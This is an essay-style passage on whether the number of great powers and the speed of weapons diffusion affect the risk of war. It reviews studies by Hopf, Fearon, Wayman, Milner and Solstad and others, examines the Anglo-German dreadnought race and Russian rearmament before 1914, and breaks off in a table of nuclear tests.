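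A single comparison like this can count against polarity as a cause of war, but it does little to establish a rival explanation. The Italian Wars, in which France and its rivals fought for control of Italy, lasted from 1494 to 1559. A conflict that continued through a change in the number of powers would explain a steady level of war just as well. The number of poles is also open to dispute. Mearsheimer called Europe multipolar until 1945 and named Charles V among its would-be conquerors. By his count, the number of poles never fell to two, which leaves Hopf's test without a bipolar period to compare.

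In *Polarity and International Stability* (Midlarsky and Hopf, 1993), an exchange between the two, Manus Midlarsky accepted Hopf's result but not his conclusion. He proposed that the effect of polarity depends on the scarcity of what states compete for. Several powers fight over scarce things more than two would, but the number of powers matters little when those things are plentiful. This would explain why the change of 1521 made so little difference, and why multipolarity went with increased conflict in the early seventeenth and early twentieth centuries. Hopf replied that the idea needed more development but might be compatible with his own. However, Midlarsky explains three periods with two causes, and with so few periods almost any additional cause can be made to fit.

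### Testing offence against defence

If the offence-defence balance explains war better than the number of powers does, it should pass tests of its own. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found that few scholars had tested it. Most had drawn their hypotheses from the First World War and used the same war as their main evidence. Stephen Van Evera had surveyed Europe after 1815 and concluded that war was more common when offence had the advantage. But he counted diplomacy as part of the balance, above all whether Britain was acting to restrain aggressors. Fearon objected that this comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to avoid it. Hopf's inclusion of strategic beliefs is open to a milder form of the same objection.

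Fearon defined the offence-defence balance as the difference between what a state can expect from attacking and what it can expect from defending. People easily confuse this with the balance of power. German skill with tanks raised Germany's chance of winning in 1940, but if it would have helped Germany just as much in defence, it changed the balance of power and not the offence-defence balance. While one state alone has mastered a weapon, its rivals see only a stronger opponent, and they cannot see whether the weapon favours the attacker until it spreads and they master it too.

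Fearon inferred the balance between offence and defence from the wars themselves instead of classifying weapons one by one. He took long wars of attrition between equal opponents as a sign that defence had the advantage, and short wars with decisive battles as a sign that offence did. By this measure, defence had the advantage in Europe from 1648 to 1789, and offence from 1815 to 1914. Yet wars were more frequent and on average bloodier in the earlier period, the reverse of what offence-defence theory predicts. Fearon explains this by arguing that a strong offence makes war riskier for rulers. An eighteenth-century king could lose a war on his borders and keep his throne, but after Napoleon, a ruler who lost a war could face an enemy army in his capital.

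Fearon acknowledged two facts that count against his view. Distance and nuclear weapons both favour defence, and distant states have fought far less often than neighbours, while the major powers have not fought each other since they acquired nuclear weapons. His measure is also limited because it uses only the wars that happened. If nineteenth-century governments avoided wars they expected to be long, the wars they did fight would look short and decisive whatever the technology.

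A stronger offence may make war more likely without leaving states worse off. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two identical states that arm and decide whether to attack. When defence is very strong, a small army is enough to deter, and both states are best off. As offence grows stronger, each must spend more on arms to keep the peace, and at some point they fight. Welfare is lowest at intermediate levels of offensive strength, where deterrence is expensive and wars are long. When offence is very strong, wars are likely but short, and the winner no longer needs an army against its rival.

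Powell argued that the cost of deterrence can itself lead to war, and an example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose each state has resources worth 1 per period and gets issues worth 0.25 in peace, with *d* again at 0.9. If it spends 0.1 per period on arms, peace is worth (1 − 0.1 + 0.25)/0.1 = 11.5. A state that wins a war gets the remaining issues and the rival's territory, which is worth 0.5 per period, but bears war costs of 0.1 per period. War is then worth 0.9 plus 17.5 times the chance of winning, so a state attacks only if that chance is above 61%. If deterrence costs 0.3 per period, peace is worth 9.5 and the threshold drops to about 50%.

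Bressler and colleagues cite the Qin, who unified China in a nine-year campaign that ended more than two centuries of war. But their model has no third states that might join in, and the winner gains by eliminating the other state. They also warn that governments have often expected a quick victory and instead fought years of attrition, as Japan did in China after 1937 and Iraq did in Iran after 1980.

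### Counting wars among the great powers

J. David Singer, who together with Deutsch had argued for multipolarity in 1964, later tested the question on data with Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey. Their *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965* (1972) measured how unequally the major powers shared population, industry and military strength, and compared this with the amount of war that followed, in *nation-months* (three states at war for ten months make thirty). There was less war in the nineteenth century when the powers were more equal, but in the twentieth there was less when power was more concentrated. The two results roughly cancel out over the whole period.

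Wayman suspected in *Bipolarity and War* (1984) that scholars were using "bipolar" to mean two different things. A system can be bipolar in power, with two states far stronger than the rest, or bipolar in alliances, with nearly every state in one of two hostile camps. During the Second World War, alliances were bipolar but power was not, since Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union depended on each other. By the early 1970s, power was bipolar but the camps had loosened. Waltz's argument is mainly about power and Deutsch and Singer's is mainly about alignments, so both could be right.

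Wayman measured polarity about every five years from 1815 to 1965, when there were between four and eight major powers. He called a system bipolar in power if the two strongest held more than half of all the major powers' capabilities. For alliances, he counted each bloc of states with mutual defence pacts as one pole, and each power outside a bloc as another, then divided the number of poles by the number of powers. If three of five powers form a bloc, there are three poles and the index is 3/5 = 0.6. A low value means the powers have gathered into blocs. The two kinds of polarity were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.12 depending on the measure of power.

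Power was multipolar 34% of the time, and 27% of the major powers' wars broke out in those years, so wars were if anything slightly less frequent than under bipolarity. But three-quarters of the wars under multipolarity were of high magnitude, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those under bipolarity were of low magnitude. Moving the dividing lines weakens this association but doesn't reverse it. These results support Waltz on the size of wars but not on their frequency.

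Wayman expected two tight alliance blocs to make war more likely, but his analysis, which he called preliminary, tested the amount of war rather than how often it broke out. In the twentieth century, a loosening of the blocs was followed by less war in the next few years (a correlation of −0.56 between the changes in each). In the nineteenth century, looser blocs preceded more war. Wayman suggested that nineteenth-century governments may have left their alliances because they saw war coming and wanted freedom to act. If so, the prospect of war was changing the alliances, and the correlation cannot show how alliances affect war.

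Levy's own test, *The Polarity of the System and International Stability* (1985), goes back to 1495. Later writers usually cite it for a finding like Wayman's, that wars were more frequent in bipolar periods but more severe in multipolar ones.

Results can also depend heavily on which states a scholar counts. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, using alliances among all states, found more war when there were more separate groups, the opposite of Wayman's result for the twentieth century. He counted pairs of groups instead of pairs of powers. In 1960 one of his eleven groups consisted of Finland and Mongolia, and it raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as NATO did. His measure makes the 1950s one of the four most multipolar decades in the record, while Wayman's makes them the most bipolar since Napoleon. Wayman's choice is better suited to a question about war between major powers.

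### Systems with three powers

Most of these studies put systems of three powers in the same class as systems of six. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, argues that tripolar systems are a separate type and the most prone to war, mainly because two powers may combine against the third, a danger Mearsheimer noted. The opposing view, which Motin attributes to R. Harrison Wagner, is that the third power will always rescue a victim to avoid facing the winner alone, so no power has much reason to attack.

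Motin expects the two weaker powers to side against the strongest. Suppose A has 9 units of power, B has 6 and C has 3, and the winners divide the loser's resources roughly in proportion to their own.

| Alliance | Loser | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | A 11, B 7 |
| A and C | B | A 13, C 5 |
| B and C | A | B 12, C 6 |

B and C each do best by joining the other. But C still ends up facing a neighbour twice as strong, so it would do better to stop the war before A is destroyed. This is close to Wagner's reasoning. The example predicts who will side with whom more convincingly than it predicts war.

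Motin looked for evidence in the ancient world because he found no clear tripolar system in modern times. His cases are the eastern Mediterranean under the successors of Alexander's generals in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and China in the sixth. Because the records are poor, he counted only *central wars*, intense conflicts that involve most of the great powers and may threaten the survival of at least one.

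That measure biases the comparison against tripolar systems. A war between two powers counts as a central war in a system of three, because it involves most of them, but in a system of five a war must involve at least three. Motin also chose all three cases because they were tripolar, so comparing tripolarity with other systems requires other evidence. The cases support the narrower claim that having three powers does not guarantee peace. Motin considers today's world tripolar, with Russia as the third pole, whereas He and colleagues see only two poles.

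### Why so few cases settle so little

The statistical studies have fewer independent cases than observations. Wayman's 31 readings describe one group of states, and most of its members were still in it five years later. A war that involves six powers is also one event with one set of causes, even if it adds hundreds of nation-months to the total. Answering the question requires comparing separate international systems, and Europe since 1495 offers only a few periods that scholars might treat as such.

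Suppose there are six historical periods, two bipolar and four multipolar, and that a major war occurred in every multipolar period and in neither bipolar one. Even if polarity had no effect, there would be a 1 in 15 chance that the two peaceful periods were the bipolar ones. Such a record would be suggestive at best, and the real one is weaker because Hopf's bipolar period was full of wars. That leaves the Cold War as the only peaceful bipolar case, and it is also the only one with nuclear weapons.

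Scholars can enlarge the sample by going back to ancient China or Greece, but the weapons, governments and quality of the records differ too. They can also divide the same centuries into shorter intervals, but this adds observations without adding international systems. The evidence does count against claims that either two poles or several reliably prevent war, since wars broke out under two poles in the sixteenth century and under several in 1914. But a moderate effect in either direction could easily go undetected.

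### Several powers may themselves speed up diffusion

The number of powers may affect how quickly technology spreads, as well as the risk of war. In *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), Milner and Solstad found that adoption of many technologies across many countries was faster in periods when power was less concentrated.

Their explanation begins with domestic politics. A new technology threatens established firms, which press the government to block it, while consumers stand to gain. The government must also consider a possible dispute with a foreign state. If states differ greatly in strength, the weaker side usually backs down, and the small amount of capability a technology adds rarely changes which side is weaker. If they are nearly equal, more disputes are close contests, so the added capability is worth more and the government has a stronger reason to overrule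 the firms. Supply may matter too, since two dominant states can agree to withhold a technology more easily than six can.

To measure concentration, Milner and Solstad used each state's average share of six world totals: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. If *s* is a state's share and *n* the number of states, the measure is

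√[(Σ*s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)].

The measure is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. Since 1816 it has ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. In a hypothetical world of 100 states, where the smaller states share the remainder equally, two powers with 30% each give a value of 0.42, and five powers with 12% each give 0.25. But a single power with 40% gives 0.39, nearly the same as the two-power case. The measure therefore distinguishes a few powers from many but hardly distinguishes one from two.

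Their data cover twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and computers, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each technology, country and year, they calculated the growth in units per person. They stopped counting each technology once its use began to fall in the leading country, so that a country that replaced telegrams with telephones would not appear to be falling behind. They used ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data, on 82,567 observations, allowing for war, civil war, democracy and how near other users were.

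The estimated coefficient on concentration is −0.336, so a fall of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, raises yearly growth by about 1.3 percentage points, from 4.26% to 5.6%. At this 31% faster rate, use per person doubles in about 12 years instead of about 16.

Concentration has only one value per year, however, so the 82,567 observations contain fewer than 200 different values of it. Milner and Solstad therefore repeated the test on 188 yearly world averages and got a similar coefficient, −0.352. When they also included the previous year's adoption rate, the same-year coefficient shrank to −0.066. But 81% of any increase in adoption carries over into the next year, so the effect seems to build up over several years. A lasting change in concentration would still have a total effect of −0.066/(1 − 0.81), or about −0.35.

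They also used Granger tests to check the direction of the relationship. These tests measure whether adding the past values of one series improves a forecast of another series based on its own past. Past concentration helped to predict adoption, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration. Changes in concentration therefore tend to come first, though a third factor could still cause both. Another check supports their explanation more directly. When they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign rival, the effect grew by about 20%.

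Their historical example is Sweden, whose parliament had refused to pay for railways for more than a quarter of a century. It approved large public investment soon after the Crimean War began in 1853, and supporters compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15% of government revenue. But concentration of power had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which by their estimate would add less than half a percentage point to yearly growth. The war among great powers probably did more to persuade Swedes than the gradual evening out of power before it.

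The evidence is weaker for the number of powers than for concentration. Milner and Solstad, in *Online Appendix*, also count the coalitions that could control at least half of the great powers' resources without any unnecessary member. This measure is closer to a count of poles because it rises as great powers become more numerous or more equal. In the yearly world averages, its effect on technology adoption falls to zero once they account for the spread of democracy.

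The appendix also tests whether less concentrated power goes with more conflict, as their explanation requires. Military disputes and wars both tend to be more numerous when power is less concentrated. Concentration accounts for 31% of the yearly variation in the number of disputes and about 12% of the variation in the number of wars. But it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the share of states that enter a dispute, so much of the link may reflect the growing number of states. The number of viable coalitions has no detectable relationship with the number of wars, which fits the inconclusive results for the great powers alone.

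If Milner and Solstad are right, the number of powers and the speed of diffusion are distinct but do not vary independently. Some wars in a multipolar period may result from the fast spread of weapons, which multipolarity itself encouraged. A scholar who compares only periods with equally fast diffusion will miss this part of multipolarity's effect, while one who ignores diffusion will attribute the whole effect to the number of powers. Fear of war can also speed up adoption and make alliances shift, as in Sweden and perhaps in Wayman's nineteenth century. Over the long run, as Milner and Solstad accept, adoption probably also changes the distribution of power.

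History probably has more cases of several powers where technology spread quickly, and of two powers where it spread slowly, than of the reverse pairings. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the number of powers on war from the effect of how fast technology spread.

### Shorter delays, but shallower use

The speed of diffusion has also changed for reasons unrelated to the number of powers. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries. For each country, it estimates the *adoption lag*, which is the time from a technology's invention to its arrival there, and the *intensity of use*, which is how much the country uses the technology after that, allowing for income. The table gives averages across countries, with the intensities converted from the paper's logarithms.

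| Technology | Year of invention | Adoption lag in years | Intensity of use (advanced economies = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

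The adoption lag is on average about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, and it has shortened faster in developing economies than in advanced ones. Part of this decline arises because the data end in 2023, so they cannot include a country that will adopt a 2009 technology thirty years after its invention. But lags were already shortening among technologies old enough for such late adopters to appear. Only 57% of the estimates were plausible and precise enough to use.

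Intensity of use has not caught up in the same way. Developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones by the paper's main estimate, and 44% by another. Among technologies invented before 1990, the more recent ones had wider gaps. Fink and colleagues see signs of a reversal in mobile networks, where developing economies match or exceed the advanced level, but their data for 2G, 3G and 4G measure how many people live within reach of a network, not how much they use it. For computers and the internet, where the data are closer to measuring actual use, developing economies still average half the advanced level or less.

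The balance of power depends less on when a state first uses a technology than on how long it takes to reach the leader's level of use, and that delay has shortened much less than the delay before first use.

The lags may also make it possible to study the speed of spread separately from the number of powers. Fink and colleagues date personal computers, mobile phones and electric cars all to 1973, so all three started out in a bipolar world. Computers and mobile phones took an average of 14 years to reach a country, and electric cars took 37. Considered alone, differences between technologies account for 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries account for 28%. Some of the 58% reflects when each technology appeared, but the comparison from 1973 shows that speed can vary widely under the same distribution of power.

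## Europe before 1914, when several powers copied each other's weapons quickly

In the decade before the First World War, Europe had six great powers, and a new weapon usually reached most of them within a few years. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance. France and Russia had their own alliance, and Britain moved closer to both after settling colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Stevenson (2016) found in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* that the six powers raised their military spending by about 50% in nominal terms between 1908 and 1913.

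Europe had two arms races at the same time in these years. At sea, Germany copied a British weapon. On land, Russia recovered from a defeat and began to outgrow its neighbours, mostly with weapons that every large army already had. The spread of a weapon and a shift in power usually happen together, but here historians can study them more or less separately.

### The dreadnought and its copies

The British battleship HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906. Eric Dorn Brose compares it with the newest battleships of 1904 in *arms race prior to 1914 armament policy*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Those ships displaced about 12,000 tons, reached 18 knots and typically carried four 12-inch guns. *Dreadnought* displaced nearly 18,000 tons, reached 21 knots and carried ten such guns. Its heavy guns were all the same size, which also made aiming easier. At long range,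 gunners corrected their aim by watching where shells splashed, and on older ships they could confuse the splashes of large and small guns.

Britain had the most to lose from this change because it owned the most older ships. In 1904 it had 39 battleships built or under construction, while Germany had 24. A naval annual of the time rated *Dreadnought* equal to two or three ordinary battleships. At three to one, five German dreadnoughts would have offset Britain's lead of 15 older ships if Britain had built no more. But Britain could not have preserved that lead by declining to build *Dreadnought*. Five months before *Dreadnought* was laid down, Japan had laid down a battleship meant to carry only heavy guns, and American designers had begun work on one in 1904.

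German officials learned of the new design long before German yards could build it. Germany's naval attaché in London reported early in 1905 that Britain was planning a new class of battleship, and by autumn Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German building programme, had decided to match it. Germany launched its first dreadnought in 1908, two years after Britain. By 1910 it had four in service, plus a battle cruiser, a faster type with similar guns but usually thinner armour. Britain already had seven ships of the two types by 1909. The German dreadnoughts were a little slower but better armoured, and by 1914 the German navy was also ahead in gunnery.

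Other European powers copied the ship more slowly. By 1914–15 France and Italy had completed four each, Austria-Hungary three and Russia none, although Russia spent nearly as much on shipbuilding in 1913 as Germany did.

The naval race left the British and German fleets in roughly the same proportion as before. Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) gives higher totals for 1914 than Brose because it includes ships under construction.

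| | Britain | Germany | German ships per 100 British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships built or under construction, 1904 | 39 | 24 | 62 |
| Dreadnoughts and battle cruisers completed, 1914–15 | 34 | 22 | 65 |
| The same types, including ships under construction, 1914 | 45 | 26 | 58 |

Tirpitz wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, which he thought would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power. He nearly reached that ratio in completed ships, but the British government built more ships and made no such concession.

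German shipyards could copy the dreadnought, but Britain stayed ahead because the German state lacked the adoption capacity, in this case the money, to build as large a fleet. Britain's central government could tax incomes and wealth, and its army was small. Germany's central government relied on consumption taxes until 1913, borrowed to pay for half of its new dreadnoughts, and also had to fund a large army. In 1913 Britain spent £48.8 million on its navy, about twice as much as Germany.

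A leading power whose rivals are copying its main weapon has a motive for preventive war, and some Germans feared a surprise British attack on their fleet. Britain never launched one. It could keep its lead by building more ships, which cost far less than a war and didn't require trusting German promises.

Germany's naval effort slackened from about 1912. After a confrontation with France over Morocco in 1911, the government gave the army priority. Shipbuilding budgets fell by 15% after 1911, while army spending rose by two-thirds in two years. Brose, writing in 1914-1918-online, describes shipbuilding as accelerating until 1914, but this refers mainly to the number and size of the ships, many of which Germany had ordered earlier. Bönker considers the naval race decided almost as soon as it started and denies that it caused the decision for war in 1914.

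Germany lost the naval race, but the race still affected the war. In October 1913 Tirpitz feared his fleet policy had been in vain, and Bönker thinks panic over Germany's place in the world made its leaders more willing to take risks in July 1914. The race also gave Britain a reason to fight, since ministers feared Germany would dominate the seas if it eliminated the French fleet. Naval competition therefore probably did more to widen the war than to start it. This fits the statistical finding that wars among several powers were larger, though not more frequent.

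### Two ships that Britain kept

The Ottoman Empire tried to buy dreadnoughts. British yards had completed two by the summer of 1914, and Turkish crews had arrived to collect them. Britain seized both ships in early August, days before they were due to sail. If Britain regarded the Ottomans as possible enemies, the seizure changed the naval balance by four ships, since the Ottomans had two fewer and Britain had two more.

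The Ottoman government had negotiated an alliance with Germany in late July, but most of its leaders saw it mainly as protection against Russia and did not want to fight Britain and France as well. After Britain seized the ships, Cemal Pasha, one of the three most powerful ministers, demanded that it repay £5 million and then that it return them. Germany offered to cover the loss if the empire entered the war, and it transferred the battle cruiser *Goeben* and a light cruiser to the Turkish navy. In late October *Goeben* led an attack on Russia's Black Sea coast, which brought the empire into the war.

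Brose counts the seizure among the main reasons for this decision. But the alliance predated the seizure, and Enver Pasha, another of the three ministers, already favoured war. The seizure probably mattered most because it turned hesitant ministers and public opinion against Britain.

A state that buys a weapon depends on the supplier until delivery, and often afterwards for parts and ammunition. Foreign users of two American AI models were in a similar position in June 2026, when the United States suspended their access. But cutting off a customer is also risky for the supplier, and more so in a multipolar system, where the customer has other powers to turn to.

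### Russia's recovery and the German timetable

After its defeat by Japan in 1904–05, Russia could not threaten central Europe for several years. Good harvests after 1909 raised the government's revenue, and it spent much of this on rearmament. In 1910 it reorganised the army so that units could reach wartime strength faster. Stevenson regards this reorganisation as the most likely start of the land arms race, although Russia's war plan that year was defensive.

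Faster Russian mobilisation alarmed German generals because they planned to defeat France before turning east. In December 1913 France and Russia agreed on new railways that would carry Russian divisions to the front up to 30% faster by 1917–18. Russia's "Great Programme" would also expand its peacetime army by 45%, to 1,885,000 men, by 1917. It would give the army 8,358 quick-firing field guns, compared with Germany's 6,004 in 1914. The Russian legislature gave the programme final approval on 7 July 1914, nine days after a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo.

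| | Peacetime army, 1904 | Peacetime army, 1914 | Army spending, 1904 | Army spending, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 607,000 | 811,000 | £36.6m | £78.3m |
| Austria-Hungary | 362,000 | 494,000 | £17.6m | £34.4m |
| France | 575,000 | 850,000 | £28.0m | £44.2m |
| Russia | 1,100,000 | 1,300,000 (1913) | £39.4m | £75.8m |

Little of this shift came from the spread of new weapons. By 1910 the large armies had mostly finished adopting magazine rifles and quick-firing field guns, and Stevenson estimates that equipment made up less than a quarter of continental army budgets. Brose gives technology a larger role and points out that spending grew faster than troop numbers. In Germany, spending more than doubled while the army grew by a third. But armies also spend money on things like training, barracks and fortresses, so this gap is a poor measure of spending on new weapons. Stevenson's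 estimate is more direct evidence.

The earlier spread of rifles and field guns may still have contributed indirectly. When armies have similar weapons, the number of trained men and the speed of the railways matter more. Russia was increasing both, and Germany could not match its population.

German leaders left a fairly clear record of their fears. In March 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, told the chancellor that the army was in a relatively strong position. France had just lengthened military service from two years to three, and two-thirds of its soldiers were new conscripts. By 1916 that reform would strengthen the French army, and a year or two later the Russian railways and the Great Programme would be complete. In early June Moltke remarked, "We are ready—the sooner, the better for us." After the war Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, chancellor in 1914, admitted that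 it had been "in a way" a preventive war. The generals had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time.

Bethmann Hollweg was explaining a lost war and had reason to shift some of the blame to the generals. Moltke wanted an early war, but in spring 1914 he was also pressing for another increase in the army to meet the threat. By May it was clear that parliament would not fund it. The left refused more taxes on consumption, and the right was already protesting against a new tax on wealth. This resembles Powell's route to war, in which deterring a rival becomes more expensive than fighting it. Stevenson finds no conclusive evidence that Germany rearmed to start a general war, though its leaders had considered starting one since at least 1912.

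### Chain-ganging and buck-passing

A quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia brought in five great powers within days, which German fear of Russia does not by itself explain. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, attributed the war's spread to how allies behave in a multipolar system. *Chain-ganging* means following an ally into its war because one's own security depends on its survival. *Buck-passing* means leaving other states to resist a threat. Waltz's theory predicted that states in a multipolar system would tend towards both mistakes, but not which one they would make.

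Christensen and Snyder proposed that the choice depends on whether leaders believe attack or defence has the advantage. If leaders expect attacks to succeed quickly, they fear that an ally could be defeated within weeks and that, if they wait, they may have to face the winner alone. They therefore support the ally at once, even in a quarrel they would have preferred to avoid. If leaders expect defence to hold, they can let others do the fighting and join later if necessary.

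Geography strengthened this effect in Europe, where France and Russia lay on opposite sides of Germany and each could relieve the other only by attacking. In 1910 the French military attaché in Berlin wrote that the first battles would probably decide a campaign by 20 or 30 days after mobilisation. If he was right, neither ally could wait to see how the other fared. In the late 1930s, by contrast, Stalin expected Britain and France to hold out against Germany for a long time, and stayed out of the war. Germany then defeated France in six weeks and attacked the Soviet Union a year later.

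The theory explains how war spread in 1914 better than it explains why war began that year. The same alliances existed in 1908–09, when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, and in 1912–13, during the Balkan Wars, but neither crisis led to a general war. Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance, and in 1913 its naval staff planned jointly with the Austrians for a war in the Mediterranean. Both staffs were confident of winning in 1914 or 1915 but no later, because France would have more dreadnoughts after that. Despite the alliance and the approaching deadline, Italy stayed neutral in August 1914.

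Austria-Hungary's chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, accepted that a European war was conceivable only with German support, which Germany gave willingly. Germany's dependence on its ally limited its choices, as Waltz argued, but German leaders also had their own reasons for risking war.

### The belief that conquest was easy

Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a larger role to beliefs about how easy it is to attack. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), he listed ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely, and argued that mistakenly believing conquest is easy has the same effects. In his account, states seek more territory for safety and resist each other's gains more fiercely. They also gain more from striking first and have stronger reasons to fight before they weaken. Negotiation becomes harder,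 secrecy increases and arms races speed up.

Van Evera attributes much of what happened in 1914 to this mistaken belief. German leaders thought they needed a larger empire to be safe and could conquer one. They feared Russia's growth because they assumed a stronger Russia could overrun them. Austria-Hungary and Germany hoped to crush Serbia before other powers could react, while Russia and France thought they could not accept such a gain. Once armies began to mobilise, each general staff feared falling behind.

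The belief also affects how dangerous a change in numbers seems. Van Evera noted that a shift from two to one in a state's favour to two to one against it matters little if attackers need three to one to conquer, but matters enormously if they need only 1.5 to one. In 1914 France and Russia together had about 1.65 peacetime soldiers for every one in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Russia's programme alone would have raised this to about 2.1 by 1917. Germany and Austria-Hungary would still have been safe then if attackers needed three to one, but the programme would have carried France and Russia past a threshold of two to one. These are peacetime figures, and armies grew several times over on mobilisation, but they show why the same programme could look manageable or fatal depending on the ratio attackers were thought to need.

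When war came, neither side won the quick victory it had planned, and by the end of 1914 the armies in the west were stuck in trenches.

Van Evera accepted the logic of Fearon's argument that a strong offence should make rulers cautious, but replied that very few policymakers in history have reasoned this way.

A greater difficulty is that the armies' strength and their beliefs about attacking changed together. In 1912 Russia replaced its cautious war plan with one for immediate invasions of Germany and Austria-Hungary, and in 1913–14 France replaced a counterattack with an immediate offensive. Rifles and field guns had changed little in the meantime, but both armies had grown stronger. They may have planned to attack because they thought they could now win, not because they thought attacking had become easier in general. Brose also describes Moltke as having no illusions about the ferocity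 of modern warfare, so he may have believed he had to attack soon without expecting it to be easy.

### Copeland's condition for a major war

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland put less weight on beliefs about attack and more on decline. He argued that the states that start major wars are usually strong ones that expect a deep and lasting decline, and that how strong they must be depends on the number of great powers. When there are two, a declining state can attack even if it is only about equal to its rival, because it has one opponent to defeat. When there are several, it must be much stronger than each of the others. Otherwise, even a successful war against one would leave it too weak to resist the rest, and the others might combine against it from the start.

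If Copeland is right, having several powers prevents some preventive wars that two powers would fight. Austria-Hungary fits this well, because it was also declining but its chief of staff knew it could not start a European war alone. Copeland considered Germany markedly stronger than each of its rivals, and thought its leaders wanted a major war in July 1914 and tried to make Russia look responsible.

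Germany's superiority is less obvious in the figures. In 1913 it spent only 3% more on its army than Russia, and both France and Russia had more soldiers in peacetime. Germany's advantages were in quality and organisation. For example, it had about 400 heavy 150-millimetre field guns to France's 104 comparable pieces, and it could mobilise faster than Russia. Its victories over Russia later in the war support Copeland's judgement. But it is hard to say in advance how much better an army must be to count as markedly stronger, and there is a danger of inferring an army's strength from the fact that it attacked.

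Britain poses a different difficulty for Copeland's argument. Its navy was clearly stronger than any single rival's and it had reason to fear decline, but it did not attack Germany's growing fleet. Copeland could reply that Britain's decline was neither deep nor inevitable as long as it could outbuild Germany. If so, predicting war requires knowing the cost of staying ahead as well as the number and strength of the powers.

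### The crisis and the choices made in it

Some historians put more weight on the decisions of July 1914 than on the balance of power. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spread responsibility across several governments. He emphasised that France and Russia had let their alliance become tied to Balkan quarrels, so a clash between Austria-Hungary and Serbia could activate it. Jack Levy, in *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990), argued that German leaders preferred a local war and counted on Britain to stay neutral. By the time they learned otherwise, they had few ways to turn back.

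These accounts help address a weakness in the preventive-war explanation. If Russia was going to be much stronger by 1917, it should have avoided war in 1914, even if that meant abandoning Serbia. It had backed down over Bosnia in 1909 because its forces were not ready, but in 1914 its war and navy ministers supported a firm stand. Russia's leaders felt stronger than in 1909 and did not want another humiliation, and French generals had been telling them since 1912 that the two countries could win. A rising power may be in a particularly dangerous position when it is strong enough to resist but not yet to be safe.

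Earlier crises had also fed the arms race. Russia's humiliation in 1909 encouraged it to reorganise its army in 1910, which alarmed Germany. The Moroccan crisis of 1911 shifted Germany's attention back to its army, and the Balkan Wars led to the German army law of 1913, to which France responded with three-year military service. Stevenson judged that the arms race and the shift in the military balance were necessary for the war but by no means sufficient. His claim that they were necessary depends on what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe. But the approaching completion of the Russian and French programmes helps explain why German leaders took a risk in 1914 that they had avoided in earlier crises.

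### Two earlier races for comparison

Stevenson compared the race before 1914 with one between France and Prussia from 1866 to 1870. Europe had several great powers then, but only these two were competing, and neither had a great-power ally in the war that followed. Prussia's defeat of Austria in 1866 led France to issue a million new rifles, better than the Prussian ones, while Prussia introduced new steel artillery. In 1870 the elder Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, thought it better to fight before France could modernise further. The French war minister also thought his army was ready and feared that parliament would soon cut its funding. The same pressure for an early war can therefore arise between two states without a system of alliances, although in 1914 the alliances determined how many other states fought.

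The naval and land races suggest that the speed of copying matters less than whether the threatened state can afford to respond. Germany began copying *Dreadnought* before its launch, and Britain answered with more ships. Russia's army programme was due to take about three years, longer than many weapons took to spread, but Germany had reached the limit of what its parliament would fund. German generals also knew when the programme was due to finish, so they could calculate when their advantage would disappear.

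The race of 1887–93, which ended in peace, shows the importance of beliefs more clearly. Russia increased its garrison in Poland from 227,000 to 610,000 men between 1883 and 1893, and German generals feared being overtaken then too. The elder Moltke called for preventive war against France in 1875 and against Russia in 1887. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck overruled him both times, with the emperor's support, and argued that rearmament could keep the peace. The generals were also losing confidence that they could win quickly, and by 1890 Moltke himself publicly doubted that quick victories over major powers were still possible. France had fortified its border, and the German army did not base its deployment plans on going through Belgium until after 1905. Beliefs were not the only difference from 1914, because Russia also turned much of its attention to Asia in the 1890s, which gave German fears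 time to subside.

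## Nuclear weapons, which spread slowly in a world of two leading powers

Before 1914, several European powers copied a new battleship within a few years. Nuclear weapons were a much larger advance, but they spread far more slowly. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and 81 years later nine states have nuclear weapons.

| State | First test | Years after the previous state |
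|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 3 |
| France | 1960 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 4 |
| Israel | about 1967 (first weapon; no acknowledged test) | 3 |
| India | 1974 | 7 |
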